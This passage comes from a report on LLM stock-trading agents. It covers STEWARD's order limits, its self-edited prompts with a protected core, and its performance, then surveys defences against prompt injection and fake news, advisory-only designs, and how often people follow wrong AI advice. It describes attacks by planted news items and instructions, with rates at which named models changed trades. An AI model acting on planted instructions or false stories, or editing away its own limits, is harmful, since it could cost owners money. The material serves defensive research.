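Sales face far fewer checks. At midday and before the close, the Position Reviewer can have a holding sold without the Risk Manager's consent. In the terms of *AuthorityLens*, it takes at least two agents to bring about a purchase ($m = 2$) but only one to bring about one of these sales. An owner who mainly fears large losses might want this because it allows fast exits. But the system has also sold unnecessarily. The README describes how it cut a holding by 73 per cent in one day while the share was still gaining strength, because the same mild warning kept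 triggering new sales. The developers then added a rule that blocks a second sale on the same day unless the model's stated reason cites a serious trigger, such as a failed thesis. This is a weaker check than the cash rule because the model writes the text being checked.

The broker account also allows more than STEWARD's rules suggest. Alpaca's *Paper Trading*, the broker's guide to its simulated accounts, lists borrowing to buy shares (margin) and short selling among their features. The ban on negative cash exists only in STEWARD's code and settings, and took effect on 19 April, eleven days after trading began. Alpaca's real-money accounts use the same API, so a user can switch the whole system to real money by changing the key and the web address.

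### Why a failed call never adds a trade

Model providers have outages, and models sometimes reply in the wrong format. STEWARD retries a failed call up to seven times, then switches to a model from a second company. If the Portfolio Manager's call still produces no usable reply, the session ends without orders and the software tries again half an hour later. If the Risk Manager's call still fails, the code rejects the plan. The software also removes invalid items from reports and ends any session that runs for more than 20 minutes.

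A missed purchase gives up a possible profit, and the system can usually try again the next day, whereas an unchecked purchase puts money at risk at once. Treating silence from the Risk Manager as approval would also be a security weakness, because anyone who could make the Risk Manager crash could get a plan approved.

When the Position Reviewer fails, STEWARD makes none of the sales the reviewer might have recommended. This is not always safer, because the account then depends on the stop orders at the broker. Trading also continues when a single analyst fails. The system records the gap, and after two gaps it warns the Risk Manager, which can then reduce the purchases or allow them.

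### The part that STEWARD cannot rewrite

STEWARD also revises some of its own prompts. Every evening, code calculates how trades and forecasts turned out, and an Evening Analyst labels the mistakes. At the end of each quarter, a Meta Reflector reads that record and proposes up to three short additions to the agents' prompts. An agent that can edit its instructions might eventually remove its limits, so Feng and colleagues defined an "invariant core" that it cannot change: the order arithmetic, the blocking rules, and the prompts of the Risk Manager and the Position Reviewer.

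The proposal form enforces the protection. The field for the agent whose prompt should change accepts only six values, which do not include the Risk Manager or the Position Reviewer. The form has no field for changing code. A further check limits the length of each addition, rejects near-copies of earlier ones and bans words such as "never" and "override". The developers can undo a whole quarter's edits with one command.

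This has had only light testing, over two quarters. In the first, the gate withheld the only proposal because it was 282 characters long and the limit was 200. Feng and colleagues then replayed recorded mornings with the proposed text added to the prompt. The added text changed the Portfolio Manager's decisions no more than rerunning the old prompt did. In the second quarter, the gate accepted an addition telling the Evening Analyst to make an explicit call on shares that the system kept missing. The new wording appeared in 5 of the 20 replays where it applied and in none with the old prompt, but the agent did not name the missed shares more often. Neither proposal involved loosening a limit.

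The core also has a gap, because the Technical Analyst's prompt can be edited and that agent supplies stops and price targets to the protected arithmetic. An addition to that prompt that encouraged closer stops would produce larger positions, although the minimum stop distance and the 20 per cent cap would still apply.

### What the account earned

From 8 April to 10 September 2026, over 102 trading days, the $100,000 paper account gained 5.0 per cent, while SPY, the S&P 500 fund, gained 12.4 per cent. The account was less volatile from day to day than SPY, but its largest fall from a peak was 6.0 per cent, against 4.5 per cent for SPY. On average, it had only 56 per cent of its money invested. Feng and colleagues calculate that a mix of 56 per cent SPY and the rest in US Treasury bills would have returned 7.5 per cent, with a largest fall of 2.5 per cent. That mix would also have saved the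 owner the roughly $455 spent on model calls.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge this, and none of their claims depends on having beaten the market. They attribute much of the shortfall to what happened after the Portfolio Manager set its targets. In a simulation that follows those targets, with the Risk Manager's edits and the system's exit rules, the return is 12.2 per cent and average exposure is 79 per cent. In the account, 180 of the 492 orders were cancelled or expired unfilled. Alpaca's simulator fills a limit order to buy only when the limit is at or above the lowest asking price, so an order may not fill if the share price rises quickly. Some of the 180 may not be missed purchases, because the executor also cancels a holding's stop order before selling the holding. The blocking rules also reduced some purchases, and some stops triggered during the day and sold shares that the simulation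 kept because it used closing prices. The simulation also assumes that every order fills, so some of the 12.2 per cent return was probably never achievable.

The agents' own sales also look costly. Agents closed 306 of the 438 completed trades for a combined profit of about $800, and the shares they sold would have gained another $19,900 by the end of the study. Stops closed the other 132 for a combined profit of $3,700, and those shares would have gained only $700 more. Feng and colleagues conclude that the models should have less control over exits, but their data are mixed. Stops did worse than agents when measured over the 20 days after a sale, because the shares they sold beat the market by about 4.1 percentage points, compared with only 0.4 for shares sold by agents.

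To test whether dividing the work among several models produced better decisions, Feng and colleagues gave a single model the same raw data that the four analysts had read on 20 recorded mornings. The single model chose 5.8 shares a morning against the full system's 3.7, put 41 per cent of the account into new positions against 19 per cent, and reversed its recent decisions two and a half times as often. Over the next five days, its choices trailed the market by 1.35 percentage points (standard error 0.44), while the full system's were indistinguishable from the market. After 20 days, the single model trailed by 0.8 points, a gap within the range of chance. Removing the full system's memory made almost no difference on a single morning.

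The difference in trading behaviour is fairly convincing, but the difference in returns is not, and Feng and colleagues say that replays of this size cannot rank designs by return. The comparison also concerns only the quality of the proposals, since the same rule engine could apply to a single model's proposals.

A rival system helps show that returns and model authority are separate matters. In *Inside the Trading Loop*, Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) also use code to turn LLM analysts' reports into a portfolio. During their test, however, the paper-trading account ran entirely on fallback rules meant for when the models are unavailable, so no model influenced its trades. From 11 March to 28 August 2026 it gained 34.5 per cent, against 14.4 per cent for SPY, but its largest fall from a peak was 26.8 per cent, against 6.3 per cent for SPY. The rules targeted ten shares that had recently risen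 fast, which probably explains both the gain and the fall. In a separate reconstruction with the models switched on, Jia and colleagues let one model decide how much cash to hold. The return was close to that of a fixed 5 per cent reserve, so the extra authority seems to have made little difference.

STEWARD's 5.0 per cent is weak evidence of either skill or a lack of it. In *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 earlier studies and found that only four gave even minimal evidence from more than one kind of market. Their criteria also include trading costs, a list of shares chosen without hindsight, and at least three complete runs. STEWARD, which was not in their sample, avoids a problem that affects most of the field, because it recorded each decision before the outcome existed and so no model could have remembered the answer. But Feng and colleagues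 ran only one configuration, once, in a rising market, and the developers kept changing it until 16 July, when they froze the code and prompts for the last eight weeks.

Using simulated money matters less for returns when orders are this small. Alpaca's simulator leaves out delays, regulatory fees, dividends and the effect of an order on the price, and it will fill orders larger than the market could absorb. Most of these effects are small for an $8,300 order in a large company, but they would matter much more to a fund trading millions.

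### What the rules prevented

After the cash-only rule took effect, the account's holdings never exceeded 92 per cent of its value. This is consistent with the 90 per cent limit, which applies only at the time of a purchase and counts bets on a fall as offsetting other holdings. The Risk Manager rejected 4 of 90 plans and made 146 edits to individual fields. In the simulation, its edits cut volatility from 15.0 to 11.9 per cent and barely changed the return, so it seems to have mostly limited the size of positions.

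Feng and colleagues do not count how many purchases the blocking rules stopped, so it is hard to tell whether the models often reached the limits or rarely came near them. The circuit breaker never had to liquidate the account, so the deployment does not show how well an emergency sale would work.

Between 22 June and 29 July, a fund of semiconductor companies fell 24.6 per cent while the account lost only 0.3 per cent. Feng and colleagues write in their summary that the system "contained" the fall, but the agents had sold their chip shares in May, so the slump barely tested the rules. When Feng and colleagues applied the same rules to a simple strategy of buying recent risers, the strategy lost 27 per cent in that slump, compared with 46 per cent without the rules. The account's small loss was therefore mainly due to the models' judgement or to luck, and one slump isn't enough to tell which.

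The best evidence for the rules is a longer backtest without any language model. It covers 2015 to 2026 and simulates buying ten stocks each week, either the ten that rose most over the previous six months or ten chosen at random.

| Shares bought each week | Rules applied | Return per year | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent risers | None | 61% | 61% |
| Recent risers | Stops only | 58% | 61% |
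| Recent risers | All except the circuit breaker | 50% | 60% |
| Recent risers | All except stops | 40% | 36% |
| Recent risers | All | 41% | 33% |
| Random (median of 50 runs) | None | 17% | 37% |
| Random (median of 50 runs) | All | 14% | 28% |

The returns are unrealistically high because the shares come from a list drawn up in 2026, which favours companies that had done well by then. The comparison between rows is still useful. The rules reduced the largest fall in each of the 50 random runs, and return per unit of volatility stayed about the same. Part of the reduction comes from holding more cash, since the rules keep at least 10 per cent of the account out of the market. The cash alone would reduce a 37 per cent fall to about 34 per cent, so the other rules account for most of the improvement.

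For recent risers, the circuit breaker accounted for most of the effect and stops alone had almost none, but the live account never used the breaker. The backtest's breaker sells at the close after a 3 per cent daily loss and buys back at the next opening, whereas the live one checks every half hour and sells during the day. Every position in the backtest starts at 9 per cent of the account or less, whatever the distance to its stop, so the backtest does not test the 0.5 per cent sizing rule that reduced 120 shares to 83.

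Feng and colleagues also planted hostile news items in the recorded inputs of ten mornings. The News Intelligence agent left the item out of its report in all 20 replays. When the researchers placed an item directly in front of the Portfolio Manager, it followed the instruction in none of 30 replays, and in 23 it identified the text as planted and refused. This is a good result for the models, but with 30 attempts the true failure rate could still be near 10 per cent. The replays did not test the code, because no harmful proposal reached it. Two of the planted items asked for positions of 45 and 60 per cent, which the proposal form would have rejected. The form would accept a request for 15 per cent, and the rules after it would check the size of the order, its stop and the state of the account, but not whether the news behind it was true.

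## Keeping untrusted text away from the power to trade

If the component that reads the news can also place orders, anyone who can publish a web page can try to make it trade. In ordinary software, a processor can block the execution of anything in memory marked as data, but language models have no equivalent barrier. According to *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025), a model's next action depends on everything in its context, including tool results, so a sentence on a stranger's page can work like a request from the system's owner.

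Designers can now block such instructions fairly well. False or slanted news is harder to block, because a trading system is supposed to act on news.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) names three properties that are dangerous in combination: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate with the outside world. It advises that an agent have at most two of these in a single session until prompt injection can be reliably detected. An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, such as human approval of its actions.

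The reasoning is that an attack needs hostile text to get in, reach something valuable and then have an effect outside the system. Lobstar Wilde allowed all three.

A trading agent can lose any one of the three. With a paper account, it has nothing valuable to reach. With exchange prices as its only input, like the models in Alpha Arena, it reads almost nothing that a stranger wrote. Without an order tool, it is advisory-only. An owner who wants real trades based on news needs all three somewhere in the system, so the designer has to spread them over several components:

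| Component | Reads untrusted text | Reaches the account | Can act or send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| News reader (sensing) | Yes | No | Only requests to a fixed list of feeds |
| Account reader (sensing) | No | Yes, read-only | No |
| Strategy | Only if it receives free text | Sees the holdings | No |
| Execution | No, if it accepts only checked fields | Yes | Yes |

Sensing takes up two rows because a web request can also send data out. If one model can see the holdings and open any address, instructions planted in a web page could get it to send the holdings to an attacker's site. Meta's example of a travel assistant deals with this by letting the assistant open only addresses that trusted sources have returned.

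The "only if" in the strategy row is also needed because a stranger's words may still reach the strategy component when it reads a paragraph written by the news reader. Meta counts the properties per session and treats a fresh context as a new start, but a saved note can carry those words from one session into the next. In their code audit, Wang and Saxena found that four of the seven releases, including TradingAgents, store memory on disk and reuse it without checking what was written there.

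Meta also warns that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or misinformation in its answers.

### A reader that can only fill in a form

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six designs that restrict an agent once it has read untrusted text. One of them, which the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, divides the work between two models. A privileged model receives the owner's request and calls the tools but never sees outside text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools. If the quarantined model finds an email address in a document, it stores the address under a label. The privileged model can then tell ordinary code to send a message to the address under that label, but it cannot see the address.

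This works when the privileged model only has to pass the content along. A strategy component has to use the content to choose between buying and selling, which it can't do if it sees only a label in place of the content.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) therefore limits what the quarantined model can pass to the privileged model to whole numbers, decimals, true or false values, and choices from a list that the designer wrote in advance. None of these can hold a sentence written by an attacker. The paper also keeps lists short, because a long enough row of numbers could encode a message. In its online shopping example, the quarantined model turns each customer review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. No injection attacks succeeded in this application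 or in two others, a calendar assistant and a bug fixer, and Jacob and colleagues report that all three agents remained useful.

For the chipmaker headline, such a form might have four fields: one of 100 shares on the owner's watch list, one of 12 types of event, an outlook from −2 to +2, and a conviction of low, medium or high. The reader can then send

$$100 \times 12 \times 5 \times 3 = 18{,}000$$

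different messages, or about 14 bits of information. An attacker who completely controls the reader can choose any of them but cannot add another. The designer can therefore look for the most harmful of the 18,000 messages and work out what the rest of the system would do with it.

STEWARD's news form comes close to this, but its summary field can hold a sentence. The good result of STEWARD's planted-news test therefore depended on the model, not the form.

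Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe a version with a separate reader for each document, so that a hostile document can affect only its own result. Ordinary code then combines the results using a method that one bad value can't distort, such as taking the median. Suppose eight genuine articles about a share score 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6 for outlook, and a planted one scores 10. The average rises from 5 to about 5.6, but the median stays at 5. However, real news often breaks in one place first, and taking the median would also hide a genuine scoop. An attacker who can plant nine articles instead of one can still shift the median.

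### A plan made before the news arrives

Another of the six designs has the model commit to a list of actions before it reads anything untrusted. The list might be to fetch today's news on ten stocks, score each stock, and buy up to $2,000 of the highest-scoring one. A hostile article could not add a withdrawal or a second purchase, because the software carries out only the actions on the list.

The article can still affect what goes into those actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that has to email today's schedule to the user's boss. Text planted in the calendar can't make the assistant write to anyone else, but it can change the email's text. In the trading plan, the choice of share is the equivalent of that text, and it is most of what an attacker would want to control.

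A fixed plan also reduces usefulness more in trading than in email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that an email assistant rarely needs to choose its actions based on what it reads, so a fixed plan takes little away from it. A trader often needs to make such choices. If one of the ten companies announces at noon that it is being taken over, the sensible response may be to cancel an order or sell a holding, and neither action is on the list.

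### CaMeL and the origin of each value

CaMeL, a system that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, replaces the plan with a program. The privileged model writes the program from the owner's request alone, and quarantined models read any outside text that the program fetches. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and checks those records against a policy before each tool call.

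A trading program in this style might look like this:

```
story = fetch_news("XYZ")
score = read(story)            # quarantined model, returns -2 to +2
price = broker_price("XYZ")
if score == 2:
    order("XYZ", "buy", size = floor(2000 / price))
```

Here `story` and `score` come from the news, `price` comes from the broker, and the share, the side and the $2,000 come from the owner. If a different program set the size to 1,000 times the score, the size would be marked as depending on the news, and a policy could block the order.

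In the program above, every part of the order has a trusted origin, yet a fake story can still trigger the purchase by pushing the score to 2. A stricter tracker can mark everything under the `if` as dependent on the story, but a policy against orders that depend on news would block every trade this program is meant to make. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state the general principle that it should be impossible for untrusted input to trigger any action with harmful side effects. An email assistant can work under that principle, but taken literally, it rules out trading on the news.

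*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) offers a compromise, a system called IntentCap that assigns each field of an action to one permitted source. For example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and post the result to a software repository. Text from the PDFs may fill the body of the post, but only the user's request may supply the repository's name. Similarly, in a stock order, news text could determine which share is picked from the owner's approved list, but the account and the spending limit would have to come from the owner.

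Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four general benchmarks for agents, and the checker let through none that it should have stopped. The checks reduced usefulness only slightly. The system covered all 3,813 legitimate actions in one comparison and passed 2,554 of 2,556 checks in another. When the researchers merged the four types of source into one trusted pool, the checker wrongly accepted 94 per cent of the events it should have refused, so keeping track of origins clearly matters. But these tests used recorded events, and Zheng and colleagues have not yet measured how much delay the checks add or how the system holds up against attackers who adapt to it. Nobody has shown that the system would stay as useful in trading.

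### A valid form with false contents

If the chipmaker's contract is made up, the quarantined reader still works as designed and reports a new contract, a positive outlook and high conviction. Every field has the right type and every value has the right origin, so the system buys the shares. Jacob and colleagues explicitly exclude misleading inputs from the attacks they defend against, because such inputs leave the agent's task unchanged.

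In trading, defences against injected instructions may leave open a larger risk, which is false market information. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) compared the two kinds of attack on 15 US stocks. Instruction-style attacks changed the agent's decision in 14 per cent of runs, while fabricated or distorted market information changed it in 62 per cent. The agent's decisions never changed in 150 repeat runs without an attack, so randomness doesn't explain the difference. The 14 per cent figure slightly understates the effect of instructions, because a quarter of those attacks targeted tools that this agent didn't have, and excluding them raises it to 16 per cent.

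The agent was a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and now old model. When Wang and Saxena tried five of the strongest attacks on GPT-5, it still changed its decision in 45 per cent of cases. They also found that the way researchers present a planted item can make a model look more robust than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when a label marked the item as adversarial, but it did so in 46 per cent of runs when the item appeared as an ordinary headline, as a real fake would.

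Other researchers report smaller effects, partly because they count different things. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a study, AutoRedTrader, in which 69 per cent of fake items reached the agent's decision but only 26.7 per cent changed the trade. The survey also covers an experiment in which a rival changed how market data was presented to pricing agents, and the agents' prices shifted even though every number stayed the same. A true but one-sided report could affect a trading agent in the same way, and no check on facts, types or origins would catch it.

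### False news and false account data

A changed decision doesn't always lose money. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on returns by replaying one October's prices for about 100 Nasdaq stocks. It tested an adaptive agent, which chooses its own tools and steps, and a procedural agent, which always follows the same stages of analysis, decision and order. Each started with $5,000, and the backtest ignored trading costs.

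| What the agent received | Adaptive agent's return | Procedural agent's return |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate data, no added news | 7.81% | 0.91% and 0.99% in two runs |
| Accurate data and genuine news | 11.59% | Not reported |
| False news | 5.26% | 5.83% |
| Altered instructions | 0.89% | 0.57% |
| False records of past trades | 1.88% | −0.17% |
| False current holdings | 9.83% | −61.02% |

Genuine news helped the adaptive agent, but false news left it worse off than no news. Yan and colleagues believe the procedural agent's fixed stages partly protected it from false news. That could be right, since it kept only 27 per cent of its money invested and spread that widely, which limits the damage any one story can do. But they report no run of this agent with genuine news, and in the other experiments it earned about 1 per cent with accurate data. We therefore can't tell from its 5.83 per cent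 return with false news how much that news hurt its performance.

The false account data did far more harm. The procedural agent kept seeing shares in its account that it did not own, so it kept selling them. The backtest allowed short selling, so the agent built up a short position worth several times its capital while the market was rising. The adaptive agent kept seeing that it held none of a share it had already bought, so it bought more. Its return went up because the share was rising, and an owner who looked only at the profit would have missed the fault.

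Any of the designs above could have missed this. A false holding of 40 shares is a valid whole number, and if someone has tampered with the connection to the broker, it may also carry the right label of origin. The gate itself needs to get the holdings from the broker's records, by a route that the agent and its tools cannot alter. With those records and a rule against short selling, the procedural agent's loss could not have grown as it did.

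### Checking whether the news is true

A system can defend itself against false news by recording where each story came from (provenance) and waiting for a second, independent source (corroboration). Wang and Saxena looked for both in FARSIGHT, their review of 15 academic designs for trading agents, and none had both. Seven designs got no credit. The other eight got partial credit, six for combining signals through methods such as voting or debate and two for using curated or simulated inputs. The ratings cover only what the papers describe, so a running system could do better. Products seem no better, since none of the 26 options-trading systems in Wang and Saxena (2026), *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, authenticates its text sources.

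To test how much harm this can do, Wang and Saxena gave three newer models a position of 300 shares and a fake, unsourced headline about the company. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time and GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77 per cent of cases, nearly always the whole position. All three also sold everything when shown a copy of the fake press release that briefly cut the value of Emulex, a US technology company, by $2.2 billion in 2000.

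The models reacted differently to two other historical hoaxes, a 2013 tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account and a 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions, usually with the explanation that the story needed confirmation, while the other two mostly sold. Gemini sold in only 28 per cent of cases when the tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did, but in 96 per cent when "the President" replaced his name. Gemini had probably recognized the famous hoax, which would not help it with a new one.

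Wang and Saxena then simulated a market with 400 agents that behaved like these models. The fake headline pushed the price down by almost 10 per cent. When each agent had to wait for a second source, which the fake didn't have, the agents had no effect on the price. But if the check failed for half of the agents, for instance because another outlet had copied the story, the price still crashed in 88 per cent of runs. Checking only the source's name would probably have let the real hoaxes through too, since they came from a hacked news account, accounts with verification badges and a press-release wire.

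Corroborating news takes time, and Wang and Saxena point out in *Fake News, Real Crashes* that news loses its value within minutes. The delay does little harm when buying, since most LLM agents are too slow to profit from fresh news anyway. It matters more when a holding is falling because of news that may be true.

An extra layer between the news and the trader also reduced the effect of false information. On eight stocks, a single agent changed its decision in 75 per cent of attacked runs. When three analysts reported to an aggregator, which advised the trader, the rate was 9 per cent. When the analysts debated and the trader read the whole debate, it was 74 per cent. The false story still appeared in an analyst's or the aggregator's text in every run, so the improvement came from the trader declining to act on a more cautious summary. Without an attack, the system traded only one of the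 eight stocks, too few to tell whether the same caution would make it miss good opportunities.

### Blocking instructions and blocking influence

The distinction can be made exact. Let $u$ be all the text that outsiders wrote and $a(u)$ the order that the system sends after reading it, where sending nothing also counts as an order. A designer who blocks instructions fixes a set of permitted orders $P$ in advance and makes sure that

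$$a(u) \in P \quad \text{for every } u.$$

Blocking influence would require

$$a(u) = a(u') \quad \text{for every } u \text{ and } u',$$

which means that the system trades the same way whatever the news is. Nobody who pays for a news feed wants that. The quarantined reader, the fixed plan and CaMeL all serve to control $P$, and the most they can promise about a false story is that its effect stays within $P$.

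The worst order in $P$ therefore matters more than how well the models resist manipulation. If the system may buy up to $2,000 of any share on a list, one fake story can cause a bad $2,000 purchase, and a fake story every day for a month can cause about twenty. Permission to sell may also do harm. If a system can sell any holding at once, as STEWARD's Position Reviewer can, a frightening story could cause it to sell its whole portfolio. In Wang and Saxena's simulated crash with 400 agents, the investors who owned the agents lost 5.2 per cent of their holdings, mostly by selling near the bottom.

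*Fake News, Real Crashes* proposes limiting the size of a trade according to the strength of the evidence behind it. A report from one unconfirmed source could change only a small fraction of the portfolio, and a larger trade would need stronger support. Wang and Saxena have not tested the rule. It would also restrict trades on true stories that only one outlet has, but it lets an owner decide in advance how much of the portfolio can change in response to a single unconfirmed story.

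## Models that may only advise or veto

The strictest way to limit the damage from a false story is to bar the model from sending orders. An advisory-only model writes a report, a file or a message, and a person decides whether to trade. A veto-only model can only decline trades that ordinary code has already accepted. An account can still lose money if its owner follows bad advice or if the code picks bad trades.

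### Advice with no route to an order

Four of the 26 options-trading systems that Wang and Saxena examined were advisory-only. (An option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell shares at a fixed price by a certain date.) One of them, AI-trading-Agent, writes a daily file of recommended trades and a summary. According to its documentation, it never collects, stores or transmits the credentials of a trading account. Another, news-agent, prepares a briefing before the market opens and emails a summary to the trader. Wang and Saxena searched its code and found nothing that could reach a broker or place an order. The other two are academic designs. One of these, OQL, turns a plain-language description of a strategy into a ranked list of backtested trades.

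If the model has no credentials and no order tool, its output cannot cause an order until a person or another program acts on it, even if an attacker controls every word. In *AuthorityLens*'s terms, every group that can place an order must include a person or program other than the model.

The guarantee depends on the whole system, though, so a designer can break it by accident. A model that can operate a web browser can place orders if the owner is logged in to the broker in that browser. A script that buys whatever is in the recommendations file also lets the model cause trades, as it would if added to TradingAgents.

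The guarantee also does not cover the quality of the advice, so a planted story can still reach the briefing. Wang and Saxena put the worst loss these systems can cause by themselves at zero, but point out that a person who follows a recommendation can still lose money.

### A model that can only decline trades

The clearest veto-only example in the same review is alpaca-options-agent, a hackathon entry that traded in a paper account. It trades spreads, selling one option and buying another to limit the possible loss. Deterministic code first checks each candidate trade, including its maximum loss, and discards any that fail. The model can then decline any of the remaining trades, but it can't restore a rejected trade or propose a new one. The code sends both halves of a spread as a single order, so a veto can't leave the account with only the risky half.

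If $C$ is the set of trades that the code accepted and $S$ is the set that goes ahead, the guarantee is

$$S \subseteq C.$$

Every trade that goes ahead has therefore passed the code's rules, whatever the model read beforehand, but those rules can still allow unsafe trades. Theta Desk, the other veto-only system, runs ten checks in code before it calls the model, yet its default strategies include selling options with nothing to limit the loss. It uses only virtual money, but with real money the code could lose an unlimited amount even if the model's only error was failing to veto a trade.

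The model can also shape a portfolio by choosing which trades to decline. Suppose the code accepts ten trades, five that profit if the market rises and five that profit if it falls. By vetoing some of them, the model can produce any of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations. If a planted story leads it to decline the five bets on a fall, a balanced portfolio becomes a bet that the market will rise, even though each remaining trade still passes every check on individual trades. Both systems enforce some portfolio limits in code, which should restrict such a bet. A limit on the combined position works best if the code applies it again after the vetoes.

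A veto over sales is riskier still, because a false story could keep the account in a losing position. The designer can avoid this by letting the model veto only trades that add risk.

Neither system's vetoes have been shown to improve results. Wang and Saxena reviewed the designs but did not measure how often the models declined a trade or whether declining was right.

### Research agents at investment firms

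Large firms use a version of the advisory-only design in which the model proposes a trading rule and people decide whether to adopt it. The best-documented example is at Man Group, the world's largest listed hedge fund. AlphaGPT, a system at its quantitative equity unit, Man Numeric, generates trading ideas, writes code for them and tests them on historical data (Bloomberg Law, *Man Group Says Agentic AI Is Now Devising Quant Trading Signals*, 2025).

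Gary Collier, Man Group's chief technology officer, described the firm's process on a podcast in July 2026, according to The Transcript Desk's *One of the World's Largest Hedge Funds on Its 86x Growth*. Agents search academic papers and labelled datasets for economic ideas worth testing. Before any coding starts, an agent names the idea and explains in plain English why it might make money. Other agents write the code and run the backtests, and further agents evaluate the results. A human investment committee then decides whether the model may trade clients' money. AI Street's *Inside Man Group's AlphaGPT* adds that nobody sees AlphaGPT's output until the backtests finish, and that the system can produce a viable research concept in minutes rather than days.

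Collier thought that 15 or 20 models had passed the whole process. A year earlier, Hedgeweek's *Man Group deploys agentic AI for quant signal discovery* had reported that several dozen signals had been approved for live trading. The two figures may count different things, since a trading model can combine several signals. Collier didn't say how many proposals the committee had rejected, so it's hard to tell how demanding the review is.

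This is looser control than approving each purchase, because one approved rule can produce thousands of trades. But people can read and test a rule before it runs, and a hostile headline can't change it later. The committee's main difficulty is probably the amount of searching done before its review. Man Group's Antoine Forterre told an industry conference in June 2026 that agents sift through 40 years of data for predictors of investment performance (FIA, 2026). Suppose agents test 1,000 worthless ideas and keep any whose backtest would look that good by chance only 5 per cent of the time. About 50 will pass, and they will look promising to a committee that sees no others.

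*Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a commentary by the finance academic Sury, suggests the usual remedies: registering tests in advance, correcting for the number of tests and using data not used in the search. Finding such unused data is harder with language models because their training data contains information about the past. Sury describes research in which LLM-based trading strategies lost at least half their performance when tested beyond the period covered by the model's training data.

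Other firms describe similar arrangements. According to Sury, Bridgewater's software requires a portfolio manager to sign off on any suggested trade, and a central team at D.E. Shaw enforces prompt logging. Robeco's *Agentic AI and alpha* (2026) lists mandate boundaries and human sign-off among the things that may matter more than access to a model. Pictet Asset Management considers LLMs ill suited to predicting stock returns and uses them for tasks such as writing portfolio commentaries, coding and gathering research material.

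### How often people follow the advice

An owner who copies every recommendation has let the model decide, even if the model never has a trading key. Several experiments have measured how close people come to copying every recommendation.

The most useful one tested wrong advice. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, ran an online experiment with a final sample of 3,700 participants. Each investor decided how much of 100 units of experimental money to invest in each of six periods, then picked one of two funds that tracked the same fictional index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and took 9 per cent of the final value. Fund B charged 6 units per purchase and took 3 per cent. If an investor puts in $x$ units each period and $G$ stands for the growth of the index, the final values are

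$$V_A = 0.91\,(x-2)\,G, \qquad V_B = 0.97\,(x-6)\,G.$$

Fund A is better for contributions below about 66.7 units and Fund B is better above that, whatever the market does. Every choice therefore had a right answer, although few people would notice it immediately.

Some investors chose alone. Others had to exchange at least one message with an adviser, which was either a chatbot running GPT-5 mini or a person. The researchers randomly assigned each adviser to promote one of the two funds, so about half of the advised investors got advice to pick the worse one.

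| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Person without financial training | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser (small group) | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7 per cent of investors chose the better fund. Assuming no one switched to the fund it advised against, the neutral chatbot corrected about 65 per cent of the investors who would have chosen badly and misled about 46 per cent of those who would have chosen well. The investors' judgement therefore filtered out only some of the bad advice.

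Financial literacy did not protect people much. Investors who put in 67 units or more tended to be more financially literate, and 87.7 per cent of them chose correctly without advice. When a neutral chatbot promoted the worse fund, only 48.4 per cent did. A warning about conflicts of interest didn't help either. Users of the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, could earn a bonus depending on their choice, but they followed the advice about as often as users of the neutral chatbot.

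These figures probably overstate how often people would follow an honest model's mistakes. The chatbot was instructed to argue for the worse fund, so it was more like a model under an attacker's control. When asked neutrally which fund was better, it was right 99 per cent of the time. Participants also stood to lose less than 10 pence on average by choosing the worse fund, according to the experiment's formulas. Someone with a pension at stake might check more carefully.

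People copy advice less when they can follow it partially. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products. Each participant then saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation and could revise their choice. A bonus depended on the portfolio's simulated performance. The two groups' final portfolios differed by about 37 per cent of the gap between the two recommendations (95 per cent confidence interval 30 to 43). About 81 per cent of participants made changes, and 95 per cent of those moved towards the recommendation, typically about halfway.

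Someone who can only accept or reject a trade has no such middle option, so the fund experiment is probably the better guide to approving trades one at a time. The pension experiment also had people commit to a portfolio of their own before they saw the advice, which may have made them rely on it less. People who hold on to their own opinion may also be wrong. In the pension experiment, 27 per cent of participants believed that their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommendation, but only 3 per cent were right. Similarly, *AI Financial Advice* (2026) cites early evidence that users of an AI investment adviser who intervened more had worse returns for the risk they took. This is a correlation, and less skilled investors may intervene more.

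People also struggle to judge the advice itself. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) found that a personalized LLM adviser led to better decisions than a generic one, but participants couldn't tell which was which. In a Wharton experiment on reasoning puzzles, described by The Evidence-Based Investor, wrong answers from a chatbot lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points. Chatbot users were still more confident, whether its answers were right or wrong.

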